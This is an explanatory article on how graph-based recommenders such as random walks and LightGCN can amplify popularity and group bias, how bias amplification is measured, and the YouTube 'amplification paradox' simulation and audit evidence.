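# The amplification paradox and bias in graph-based recommender systems

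## How a recommender uses a graph of users and items

A recommender system chooses a short list of items to show each person, such as films, songs, products or other people's posts, from a catalogue too large to browse in full. Most recommenders learn what to show from records of what people chose before. In these records, a small number of items hold a large share of the choices, and social groups are not equally represented among the people who made them. Many recommenders treat the records as a graph, a network that links users to items. Following or averaging over those links can favour whatever already has many of them, so a recommender can enlarge the inequalities in its records as well as reproduce them.

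The "amplification paradox" is a related puzzle, described in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023). Audits find that recommenders favour extreme content, yet records of real use suggest that recommenders do not drive its consumption. The paper's simulation did not test graph neural networks (the newer models described below) or disparities between demographic groups.

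### The graph and the task

Collaborative filtering recommends items based on patterns in many users' past choices, without looking at what the items contain. It starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever that user clicked, bought, rated or watched that item. A user-item graph shows the same data, with users on one side, items on the other, and a link for every 1. The degree of a user or an item is the number of links it has, so an item's degree is its popularity in the data.

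Real user-item graphs are very sparse. Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at places that researchers often use for testing, has 29,858 users, 40,981 places and about 1.03 million links in the version used in *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020). That is an average of 34 links per user and 25 per place, and fewer than one in a thousand of the possible links exists. The links are typically heavily skewed towards a few very popular items, followed by a long tail of items with few links each. The cutoff for the tail is a convention. *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counts the most popular 20% of items as popular and the rest as the tail.

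For each user, the recommender ranks the items that the user has not yet chosen and shows the first k, called the top-k list. Research papers often set k at 20. A missing link between a user and an item does not mean that the user dislikes the item. Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* that people are more likely to choose what a platform shows them often, so the links reflect past exposure as well as taste.

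A small graph is enough to compare the methods. Users 1, 2, 3 and 4 all chose item X. Users 2 and 3 also chose A, and user 4 also chose B. The degrees are therefore 4 for X, 2 for A and 1 for B. User 1 chose only X, so the recommender has to recommend either A or B to user 1.

### Following links at random

The most literal way to use the graph is a random walk. A walker starts at a user, moves along a random link to one of that user's items, from there to a random user who chose the item, and from there to a random item of that second user. Three steps make the shortest walk that can reach something new. Dong, Yuan and Shi (2020), in *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation*, give the probability of ending on item i after starting from user u:

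score(u, i) = sum over all paths u → j → v → i of 1 / (d(u) · d(j) · d(v))

Here j is an item that u and another user v both chose, and d stands for degree. Each step divides by the degree of the node the walker leaves.

The walker's first step from user 1 can only go to X. The second step goes to each of the four users with probability 1/4. From users 2 and 3, the walker moves to A half of the time, so it reaches A with probability 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. It can reach B only through user 4, with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. With the remaining probability of 5/8, it returns to X, which user 1 already has.

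The walk from user 1 is therefore twice as likely to reach A as B, which matches the ratio of the two items' degrees. A one-item list for user 1 contains only A. Users 2 and 3 already have A, so the walk can offer them only B, and user 4 can be offered only A. Across all four one-item lists, A and B appear twice each, so user 1's list alone does not show amplification.

Dong and colleagues ran the three-step walk on larger graphs of film ratings from MovieLens (about 6,000 users and 3,600 films) and Netflix (9,500 users and 14,000 films), recommending 20 films to each user. In both cases, a few popular films dominated the lists and most of the catalogue rarely appeared. This pattern differed greatly from the distribution of degrees in the data. They also scored how evenly the recommendations were spread across films, on a scale where 1 means that every film appears equally often. The walk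 scored 0.012 on MovieLens, while recommending the same 20 films to every user would have scored about 0.005.

Longer walks make this worse, because as the number of steps grows, the chance of ending on an item approaches that item's share of all the links, whichever user the walk started from. In the small graph, the chances for every user approach 4/7 for X, 2/7 for A and 1/7 for B, so the ranking reflects only popularity. *Boosting Item-based Collaborative Filtering via Nearly Uncoupled Random Walks* (2019) gives this as the reason designers normally stop such walks early, and proposes a modified walk in which the starting user's influence lasts longer.

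### Averaging over similar users

An older method recommends items chosen by users who resemble the target user. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use a standard version of it in their simulation. This version measures the similarity of two users by the cosine of their rows in the table. For rows of 0s and 1s, the cosine is the number of items the two users share divided by the square root of the product of their degrees. The method then selects a fixed number of the most similar users and scores each item by the share of them who chose it, weighted by their similarity to the target user.

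This is also a graph method, because every item that two users share forms a path of two links between them, and the second user's link to another item adds a third. The method therefore sums over the same user-item-user-item paths as the walk, with different weights. In the example, users 2, 3 and 4 each share one item with user 1 and each have degree 2, so all three are equally similar to user 1. Two of them chose A and one chose B, so A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3, which keeps the two-to-one ratio.

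### Message passing and LightGCN

Newer systems give every user and every item an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. They predict how well a user and an item match by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results. The higher this sum, called the inner product, the better the predicted match.

A graph neural network computes these embeddings by message passing. It replaces each node's embedding with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings and repeats this for several rounds, or layers. After one layer, a user's embedding combines the embeddings of the items the user chose. After two, it combines the embeddings of users who chose any of those items, and after three, it includes the other items those users chose.

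LightGCN, which He and colleagues introduced in 2020, does almost nothing besides message passing. Its predecessor, NGCF, also passed each message through learned matrices and a nonlinear function, as networks for other kinds of graph do. He and colleagues found that these parts made training harder and the results worse. Without them, recall on the Gowalla dataset (the share of a user's held-out choices that appear in the top 20 recommendations) rose from 0.157 to 0.183. In 2026, Islam and colleagues still describe LightGCN as a widely used base model, and much of the research on popularity in graph recommenders is about it.

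Its update for a user u is

e(u), next layer = sum over the items i that u chose of e(i) / √(d(u) · d(i))

where e is an embedding at the current layer. The update for an item is the same with the roles swapped. A link between a user of degree 2 and an item of degree 4 thus carries weight 1/√8, or about 0.35. The division keeps the embeddings from growing with every layer; when He and colleagues removed it, training broke down numerically. The final embedding is the plain average over all the layers, including the starting one. Averaging matters because embeddings in deep layers grow too much alike, a problem that researchers call over-smoothing.

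He and colleagues calculate how strongly another user v influences user u after two layers by summing 1/d(i) over the items both chose and dividing by √(d(u) · d(v)). A shared obscure item therefore counts for more than a shared popular one. In the small graph, user 3 shares both X and A with user 2 and has an influence of 3/8, while user 4 shares only X and has an influence of 1/8. The lower weight on each link to a popular item could counter popularity bias, but popular items also have many more links, and the formula alone does not determine which effect is larger.

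LightGCN learns only the starting embeddings. Training adjusts them until the items a user chose tend to score above those the user did not choose. In *How Powerful is Graph Convolution for Recommendation?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave LightGCN random starting embeddings and left it untrained. They showed that, as the number of dimensions grows, the scores approach those given by a fixed formula that depends only on the graph. On a dataset of Amazon book purchases, that formula beat the trained LightGCN by more than 40%, so much of the model's accuracy evidently comes from the averaging.

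The formula also connects LightGCN to the random walk. With two layers, the untrained score of an item the user has not chosen again depends only on three-step paths, and it is proportional to the walk's probability divided by the square root of the item's degree. For user 1, A's score is about 1.4 times B's, compared with 2 times in the random walk, so the untrained model still favours the more popular item, but less strongly. Training then changes the starting embeddings, which can raise or lower this ratio.

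### Matrix factorisation as the comparison

Researchers usually measure what message passing adds by comparing against matrix factorisation, a similar model without it. Matrix factorisation also gives every user and item an embedding and scores pairs by inner product, but it learns the embeddings directly from the table of choices and never averages them over neighbours. LightGCN with zero layers is matrix factorisation. Adding layers doesn't change the number of learned values, and both models can be trained with the same objective. He et al. report that accuracy improves most in going from zero layers to one, and that three layers are usually enough.

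Graph models and matrix factorisation differ more clearly in code than in theory. Matrix factorisation uses the same links, and it still has to fit a popular item's embedding to all the users who chose it. Shen and colleagues proved that neighbourhood averaging, a low-rank form of matrix factorisation and LightGCN are all special cases of one framework, in which the recommender smooths a user's choices over the graph. LightGCN gradually dampens the patterns that vary sharply between linked nodes, while low-rank factorisation cuts them off at a threshold. When a graph model produces more skewed lists than matrix factorisation, the difference therefore measures the effect of one kind of smoothing against another, not the effect of using the graph's structure.

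### Who is affected, and where such systems run

Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, in *Auditing Consumer- and Producer-Fairness in Graph Collaborative Filtering*, distinguish the interests of each party. Users want relevant lists, and fairness among them means that the system serves different groups about equally well. Creators and sellers want exposure, meaning a share of the recommendation slots. The platform wants people to keep coming back, which can give it its own reason to care about items without a history. Pinterest, where people save images called pins to themed collections called boards, measured the effect of new pins by withholding them from one set of users and removing an equal amount of content at random for another. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *PinEqualizer* that new pins increased shopping sessions by 18.5% in the 2025 experiment.

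Pinterest is also the best-documented case of a large platform that recommends from a graph. Its graph links pins to boards, which take the place of users in the graphs above. *Pixie* (Eksombatchai, Jindal and colleagues, 2017) describes a random walk over 3 billion nodes and 17 billion links that answered requests within 60 milliseconds. The walk starts from pins the user recently engaged with, moves to a board that holds the pin, then to another pin on that board, and counts the visits. Pixie favors pins that it reaches from several starting pins. It adds the square roots of the visit counts from each starting pin and squares the sum, so four visits from each of two starting pins count as 16, while eight visits from one count as 8. Pixie then supplied the recommendations behind more than 80% of all engagement on the site. Its designers named Twitter's "Who to Follow", which used the graph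 of who follows whom, as the system most similar to Pixie.

Pixie was still in use in July 2026 as one of several sources of candidates. Gudmundsson and colleagues write that its graph "naturally favors" older pins because people have saved them to more boards. They have changed the walk to give extra weight to links that lead to little-explored pins.

Pinterest also uses message passing in production. *OmniSage* (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph neural network over pins, boards and users that also draws on images, text and the order of each user's actions. Its embeddings raised saves across the site by about 2.5%. By June 2026, Pinterest had a new model that uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to predict what a user will want next from the sequence of their past actions. *UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this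 model still uses OmniSage embeddings as part of its description of each pin.

Pixie and the embeddings help to gather candidates, which other models then rank using many other signals, including how often people engaged with each pin before. The graph alone therefore does not determine what a person sees, and a skew measured in LightGCN's top 20 on a research dataset may grow, shrink or disappear in a platform's final recommendations.

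## What it means for a recommender to amplify bias

Suppose 60% of the films a group of users watched last year were action films, and a recommender now gives action films 75% of the slots in the group's lists. The viewing data may already be biased. If the platform promoted action films heavily, the group may have watched 60% action films instead of, say, 50%. A recommender that gave the group 60% action films would inherit that bias unchanged. Only the increase from 60% to 75% is amplification.

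Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, apply the same idea to machine learning in general. In their definition, a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for a group more often than expected from the training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) distinguishes bias, a distortion in what a system learns, from fairness, which concerns how people want the system to behave.

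### Bias disparity

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, turned the comparison between history and recommendations into a measure. For a user group G and an item category C:

preference ratio = G's choices in C / all of G's choices

bias = preference ratio / C's share of the catalogue

bias disparity = (bias in recommendations − bias in history) / bias in history

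If action films make up 40% of the catalogue, the group's bias is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 in its history and 0.75/0.40 = 1.875 in its recommendations. The bias disparity is 0.375/1.5 = 0.25. The catalogue share cancels out, so 0.75/0.60 − 1 gives the same answer.

Because bias disparity is a relative measure, it depends on the starting share. The group's other genres fall from 40% to 25%, a bias disparity of −0.375. For action films, the maximum is 0.67 in a group whose history is 60% action and only 0.11 in a group whose history is 90% action, so the same value can mean different things for different groups.

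Group averages can also hide what happens to individuals. If half of the group watched 90% action films and the other half watched 30%, a system that gives everyone 60% has a bias disparity of zero, even though no user's recommendations match their history. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, avoids this by comparing each user's list with that user's history and calls the list calibrated if the proportions match.

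### The choice of baseline

The value of 0.25 depends on using past choices as the baseline. Other baselines give very different results for the same lists. The shares below are invented, except for those already given in the example.

| Baseline | Action films in the baseline | Relative change to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The group's past choices | 60% | +25% |
| Equal exposure for every film | 40% | +88% |
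| What the group would choose unaided | 50% | +50% |
| Another algorithm's recommendations | 80% | −6% |

Past choices are a convenient baseline because the platform already has them. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in a survey also titled *Calibrated Recommendations*, warn that old preferences may no longer apply and that matching a narrow history can make a list less diverse. Using past choices also means treating the effects of earlier promotion as taste, which leaves out the rise from 50% to 60%.

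Equal exposure doesn't depend on history, but it ignores users' tastes. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the example that recommending niche films to a general audience would increase the films' exposure but make users less satisfied. Many researchers therefore want an item's exposure to be proportional to its merit, which they usually take to be its relevance, meaning how likely users are to want it. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) objects that the field has never defined what makes an item worthy of exposure, and that relevance is only a proxy.

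What people would choose without a recommender is the baseline that comes closest to separating its effect from their own taste, but platforms cannot observe it directly. A simulation can provide this baseline because the designer sets how much each user values each item, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did. Studies of real platforms need a substitute, which on social media is usually a feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

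The essay *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (Lum and Lazovich, 2023) shows how this substitute can fail. Its simulation had 100 accounts with the same distribution of interests and an algorithm that favoured some of them regardless of relevance. For 50 rounds, users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. Lum and Lazovich then compared the favoured accounts' exposure under the algorithm with their exposure in the newest-first feed. When the favouritism had been constant, they measured no amplification, because it had also shaped whom users followed, and so the newest-first feed. When the algorithm had been unbiased in the past and then strongly favoured the same accounts, those accounts got about four times the baseline exposure. Real users don't follow accounts at random, but the problem applies to any baseline that past recommendations have shaped, including users' past choices.

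Comparing two algorithms on the same data avoids the question of what users really want. *A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches* (Chizari, Shoeibi and Moreno-García, 2022) compares graph recommenders with older methods in this way. Comparisons of LightGCN with matrix factorisation work the same way. Such comparisons can show the effect of a design choice, but the result depends on which algorithm is the baseline. In the table, 75% looks moderate next to 80%, although both exceed the percentage in the group's history.

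### Measuring exposure and accuracy

Bias disparity describes what a group of users sees, not how much exposure creators and sellers get. To measure an item's exposure, researchers count the recommendation lists that contain it, often giving less weight to lower positions. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1) for position r, so the first position counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the third as 0.5.

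The Gini index summarises how unequal exposure is. For n items, where x(i) is the exposure of item i and each pair of items counts once:

Gini index = (sum over all pairs of |x(i) − x(j)|) / (n · sum of all x(i))

The index is 0 when all items have equal exposure and close to 1 when a few items out of many have all of it. If every user gets the same k of the n items and all positions count equally, the index is 1 − k/n. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) applies the same formula to how many times users chose each item in the data. If the index is higher for the recommendations than for the data, the recommender has increased the inequality.

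The Gini index takes no account of which items have the exposure. It would stay the same if a hit film and an obscure film swapped places. The long-tail share adds this information:

long-tail share = slots that hold long-tail items / all slots

If long-tail items make up 30% of past choices but only 12% of recommendation slots, their share has fallen by 60%. *Correcting Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems via Item Loss Equalization* (2024) makes a similar comparison for each user, dividing items into three levels of popularity.

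*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) defines the exposure of a group of items as the average exposure of the items in it. Equal exposure requires two groups, such as songs by women and songs by men, to have the same average. The merit-based alternative requires exposure divided by utility to be the same for both groups, where a group's utility is how relevant its items are.

User fairness usually concerns accuracy instead:

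accuracy gap = average accuracy for group 1 − average accuracy for group 2

If the top 20 recommendations contain 20% of men's held-out choices and 15% of women's, the gap is 5 percentage points. Users' histories contain no accuracy score to compare this gap with, so a claim that a system amplifies it needs another algorithm as the baseline. A small gap doesn't show that the recommendations are good, since random lists would serve everyone about equally badly. The choice of groups also matters. *Offline Evaluation Measures* notes that recommendations can look fair by gender alone or by age alone but be extremely unfair to particular combinations of the two.

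### How a ranking cut-off amplifies

A recommender can amplify a disparity even when its scores match the data exactly, because a short list keeps only the highest scores. Suppose ten newcomers join the small graph of users 1 to 4, and each has chosen only X. From any newcomer, the three-step random walk reaches A with probability 1/14 and B with probability 1/28, again two to one. But a one-item list gives all ten newcomers' slots to A. Across all 14 users, A gets 12 slots and B gets 2, so A's share rises from 67% of the links to 86% of the slots. The Gini index for the two items rises from 0.17 to 0.36.

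If the system instead picked each newcomer's item at random in proportion to the scores, A would get about two-thirds of their slots. With two-item lists, every newcomer would see both A and B, so the two would appear equally often. The effect of the cut-off therefore depends on how many candidates there are for each slot.

Designers accept this effect because it makes recommendations more accurate. In an example from Steck, a user has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, and the system knows nothing else. Always predicting romance is right 70% of the time, while predicting each genre as often as the user watches it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Even a system that also knows which films are popular may recommend only romance. Steck estimated from MovieLens ratings that a genre's top film is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as its tenth. Since this user is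 2.33 times as likely to pick romance as action, even the tenth romance film is more likely to be chosen than the top action film, and a ten-film list contains no action. The argument holds for any model that ranks by probability, even if the data are unbiased.

Steck also tested a matrix factorisation model on MovieLens data and looked at the 10% of users whose recommendations matched their viewing histories worst. About 3% of the films these users had watched were documentaries, but their top-50 recommendations contained almost none.

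A cut-off can add to a model's own errors, as *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) shows with voter records in the United States. The researchers studied a commercial file that labels voters with their most likely race. In North Carolina, the share of voters labelled African-American was 28.2% below the self-reported share. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and choosing the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. Better probabilities reduce the part caused by labelling, but the researchers proved that it disappears only when predictions are free of error. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that amplification can also be unavoidable for the most accurate possible classifier when its input features carry little information.

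Whether a narrow list serves the user depends partly on how many of the items the user will use. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified model in which a user wants one category of item, and the system knows only the probability p that the user wants each category. If the user will use every item on the list, the best list contains only the likeliest category. If the user will use only the best few, each further item from the same category adds less, so the best list can include other categories. For long lists, each category's best share is often proportional to p raised to some power γ. A γ of 0 gives every category the same share, and a γ of 1 gives shares proportional to p. With a γ of 2, the user with the 70/30 history would get 84% romance films.

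The best γ depends on how much the items in a category differ in value. It rises above 1 when a few items are worth far more than the rest, because adding more items from the category keeps raising the chance of including an exceptional one. A list that exaggerates a user's main taste can therefore be the best list for that user.

The order within a list can also turn small differences in relevance into large differences in exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example in which a site ranks three male job applicants, with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, above three female applicants, with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. With the position weights above, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes varying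 the order from one viewing to the next, so that equally relevant items get equal exposure on average.

### When a neighbour-based recommender amplifies

Tsintzou and colleagues used synthetic data to find out when bias disparity arises. Each dataset had 1,000 users in two groups and 1,000 items in two categories. Group 1 generally favoured category 1, group 2 favoured category 2, and each user chose about 50 items. Like the recommender in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation, theirs averaged over each user's K most similar users, but it measured similarity as the number of items both users chose divided by the number that either chose. Every user got ten recommendations, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

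With groups and categories of equal size, whether the recommender amplified bias depended on how strong the preferences were. When each group made at most 60% of its choices in its favoured category, the recommendations were no more biased than the data, and sometimes less, because users had neighbours from both groups. Above 60%, the bias grew sharply, and by 80% each group received only items from its favoured category. The complete set of candidates (every item with a score above zero) was less biased than the top ten, so the ranking added bias. A larger K also increased the bias.

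The researchers then gave group 2 no preference. Group 1's bias grew even more than it did with an opposing group, and group 2's recommendations shifted towards category 1. Group 2's choices no longer offset group 1's, so the data as a whole favoured category 1.

Group size also affected bias. When both groups made 70% of their choices in their favoured category, a group with 30% of the users or fewer got less than 70% of its recommendations from that category, because the larger group's choices pulled them towards the other category. When the smaller group had between 35% and 50% of the users, the bias of both groups grew. A neutral group's recommendations shifted towards category 1 even when group 1, which preferred that category, made up only 5% of users.

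The researchers also varied the category sizes, with both preferences again at 70%. Group 1's bias grew when category 1 held at most half of the items. When category 1 held 60% to 70%, group 1 favoured it only slightly relative to its size, and the recommendations moved towards category 2, which group 2 favoured much more strongly.

In a further test, simulated users accepted about seven of their ten recommendations in each round, and the system added the accepted ones to the data. Over five rounds, weak preferences became weaker, a preference of 60% stayed about the same, and stronger ones grew.

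The researchers also checked ratings from 981 men and 278 women on MovieLens, using only action and romance films. The recommender amplified the men's preference for action. Their bias for romance fell from 0.58 to 0.28, a bias disparity of −0.51. Since the two genres had almost the same number of films, this means action rose from about 71% of the men's choices to 86% of their recommendations. The recommender also reversed the women's slight preference for romance, which made up about 51% of their choices but only 42% of their recommendations. With equal numbers of men and women, the women's lists still shifted towards action, though by less.

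Their remedy re-ranks the finished lists. When a group gets too much of one category, the algorithm replaces a user's lowest-ranked item from that category with the user's best unused item from the other category. It chooses the swap that loses the least predicted relevance each time, and stops when the group's proportions match its history. For ten users with ten slots each, moving from 75% action films to 60% takes 15 swaps. This removes bias disparity, apart from rounding, with the smallest possible loss of total predicted relevance.

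Preferences above 65% still grew somewhat over repeated rounds because users rarely accepted the swapped-in items. The researchers call their study preliminary, and it covers only one algorithm. The thresholds of 60% and 65% may not carry over to other data.

### When amplification is unfair

Different groups often have different tastes, so recommendations that reflect those tastes will also differ. Tsintzou and colleagues consider gender bias natural in clothing recommendations but undesirable in job postings. The same bias disparity could occur in both cases, so its value alone is not enough to determine whether there is a problem.

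A system can also amplify bias on one measure while reducing it on another. Li and colleagues trained LightGCN on Amazon reviews of video games, treated brands as the providers, and applied a fairness method called FOCF. The Gini index fell from 0.918 to 0.894, which suggests a small improvement. But the average of ln(mean exposure / a brand's exposure), which gives great weight to brands with almost no exposure, rose from 9.5 to 13.2. FOCF probably spread exposure more evenly among the visible brands while leaving more brands with none.

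The choice of categories can also change the result. *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) found that recommenders amplified action and science fiction on MovieLens but not comedy, the most popular genre. Comedy is popular because there are many comedies, while several of the most popular individual films, such as *The Matrix*, are action or science fiction. In *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019) used Yelp reviews of businesses and got results that likewise depended on the categories. An algorithm that also used friendships between users often had the lowest bias disparity for the ten most preferred categories, but across all categories it did not reduce the difference between men and women in how their recommendations departed from their histories.

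Singh and Joachims doubt that any single definition of a fair ranking exists, because fairness depends on context. Amplification is only a statistical change if nobody loses anything important, as when action fans get 75% action films and enjoy them. It is unfair when a person or group loses something valuable without good reason. In the hiring example, lower exposure means fewer chances of an interview, and a relevance gap of 0.03 hardly justifies such a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims add that the gap could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. A system can also be unfair without amplifying anything. If employers have discriminated for years, a recommender with a bias disparity of zero fully reproduces that discrimination.

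For these reasons, Lum and Lazovich suggest relying less on amplification as a measure. For plainly harmful content, they would count how many people see it, regardless of what a baseline algorithm would have shown. For disparities between groups, they would measure the inequality of exposure directly and also track users' satisfaction, so that a platform does not equalize exposure by showing people things they don't want.

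## The amplification paradox: why favoured content is not always consumed

The measures described so far mostly count what a recommender shows people, not what they then choose. These differ in the amplification paradox, where YouTube's recommendations seemed to favour extreme political videos but did not seem to drive people to watch them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues built a small simulation to explain how this could happen.

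### Audits and browsing records

To audit a recommender, researchers usually run bots that watch selected videos and record what the platform recommends next. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 bots. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right, then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations through 20 videos. Channels that earlier studies had classed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic made up 1.2% of the recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of all bots, and 40% of the very-right bots, received at least one such recommendation.

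Other audits had similar findings on extreme content. *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube's recommendations, covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. Audits disagree more about the recommender's political direction. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, whereas *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots and found a tilt to the left.

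Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, covering more than 21 million video views. Only 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, where a recommendation could have led to them, and 8% came from the homepage, which also shows recommendations. Another 41% came from external websites. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were no more common towards the end than at the start. People who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

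Neither method isolates the effect of the recommender. The browsing records show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. The bots recorded what YouTube offered, but Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that the bots always followed the recommendations, so their behaviour doesn't show what a person would have clicked.

The evidence that YouTube favours extreme content is also weaker than it looked when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues wrote. They relied on an earlier version of the bot audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), which reported that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, the average slant of the right-wing videos that the very-right bots watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale that ends at 1. The published paper calls this increase small and bases its concern on the problematic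 channels instead.

### A model with 600 users and 600 items

The simulation places 600 users in a line from the most left-leaning to the most right-leaning. They choose among 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Center, 125 Right and 75 Far Right items. Each item has a utility for each user, meaning how much the user values it, and all items in a topic have the same utility for a given user. The utilities follow a beta-binomial curve:

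utility of item j for user i = γ · C(n, i) · B(i + α, n − i + β) / B(α, β)

Here n is the number of users, C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n, and B is the beta function, which keeps the area under the curve fixed. The values of α and β determine where the curve peaks and how narrow it is, and γ scales its area. Each topic has its own values.

For Far Right items, α is 16 and β is 1, so the 25 or so most right-leaning users account for half of an item's total utility. The curve for Center items is almost flat. Yet a Center item's total utility is only 1.5 times that of a Far Right item. An extreme item in this model is niche because a few users value it highly and nearly everyone else values it very little. A long-tail item, by contrast, only needs to have few links.

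The recommender is the neighbour-based method from the first section, with ten neighbours for each user. It offers 20 items at a time, all new to the user.

The recommender starts with no past choices to learn from, so a burn-in phase creates them. Each user interacts with the recommender for about 60 rounds on average, and in each round picks one of the 20 items with a probability proportional to its utility. This produces about 36,000 links, a tenth of all possible links between users and items.

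The measurement phase then tests how the recommender treats newcomers. It picks a random user, temporarily replaces that user's history with a single item, and lets the user interact with the recommender again. The other users' histories stay the same.

To judge whether the recommender amplifies a topic, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues need to know what the user would have consumed without it. They call this baseline relative utility:

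relative utility = total utility of the topic's items for the user / total utility of all items for the user

The baseline is the topic's share of what the user would consume if they picked from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. With the settings above, the baseline for Far Right items is about 40% for a user further right than 95% of the others, and about 0.01% for a user in the middle.

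### Random choices and choices by utility

The first simulation imitates an audit. The user starts with one item from a topic and then picks from the recommendations at random, ignoring utility. The recommender offered more and more Far Left and Far Right items, whatever the starting topic. For users who started with a Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at step 1 to about 17% by step 20.

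Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so these users began with exposure close to that share and ended about a third above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues do not trace the cause in detail, but a likely one is that the few enthusiasts for an extreme topic have very similar histories. A user who consumes some of their items by chance therefore soon has those enthusiasts as neighbours.

In the second simulation, the user starts with an item from the topic they value most and chooses in proportion to utility. Users who started in the Center rarely received Far Left or Far Right recommendations and rarely chose them. Users who started on the Far Right did not receive or choose substantially more Far Right content than in the first simulation. For every starting topic, the share of extreme content that users consumed did not exceed its relative utility to them, so on average the recommender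 deamplified it.

Most users have little interest in extreme items and pass over the ones they see. Enthusiasts, however, want more of these items than the recommender offers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts turn to subscriptions and other websites, which would fit the large share of views of far-right content that came from external links.

The paper defines amplification in two ways that can give different results. In the description of the model, a recommender amplifies a topic for a user who consumes more of it than the baseline. In the discussion, it amplifies a topic when users who attach low utility to the topic systematically consume it. If enthusiasts with a baseline of 40% ended up consuming 60%, that would be amplification by the first definition but not the second. If a million people with a baseline of 1% consumed exactly 1%, that would not be amplification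 by the first definition, but arguably would be by the second. The simulation tests only the first definition.

### How well the assumptions hold

The explanation runs as follows:

1. Extreme content is niche, so most users attach little value to it.
2. Users choose among recommendations according to preferences that the recommendations do not change.
3. Real platforms recommend in roughly the way that a neighbour-based method does.
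4. So a bot that follows recommendations blindly sees more and more extreme content, while real users consume no more of it than they would have without the recommender.

**Extreme content is niche**, and the evidence for this is strong. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Only 6% of them watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. In the earlier browsing records, far-right channels had between 0.17% and 0.30% of all YouTube viewing time, or roughly 5% to 9% of the time spent on channels with a political label. The model comes close to this, with Far Right items holding 10% of its total utility. But it treats the two extremes as equally large,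 while the far-left audience in those records was tiny.

Nothing in the model depends on politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry.

**Users choose by fixed preferences.** Chen and colleagues tested this directly by recording both the recommendations that people saw and the ones they followed. When people were watching a video from an extremist channel, 54% of the recommendations they saw and 74% of those they followed led to extremist or "alternative" channels (channels that try to legitimise discredited views). People who were watching neither kind of channel almost never followed such a recommendation. Only 3% of participants ever followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to a channel of that type. The model predicts this pattern if a few people are very interested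 in extreme content and the rest have almost no interest in it.

Recommendations had a larger effect on choice in experiments with more ordinary political videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people used a YouTube-like site and watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose among four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four matched the slant of the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

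The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Random choices would have produced a shift of about 12 points. Participants favoured their own side by only 4 to 5 points more than they would have by choosing at random. They therefore behaved more like the random choosers in the first simulation than the model's explanation suggests. This may be because the options differed less in appeal than a far-right video and a mainstream one do for a typical viewer. Many participants also had trouble judging a video's slant by its thumbnail.

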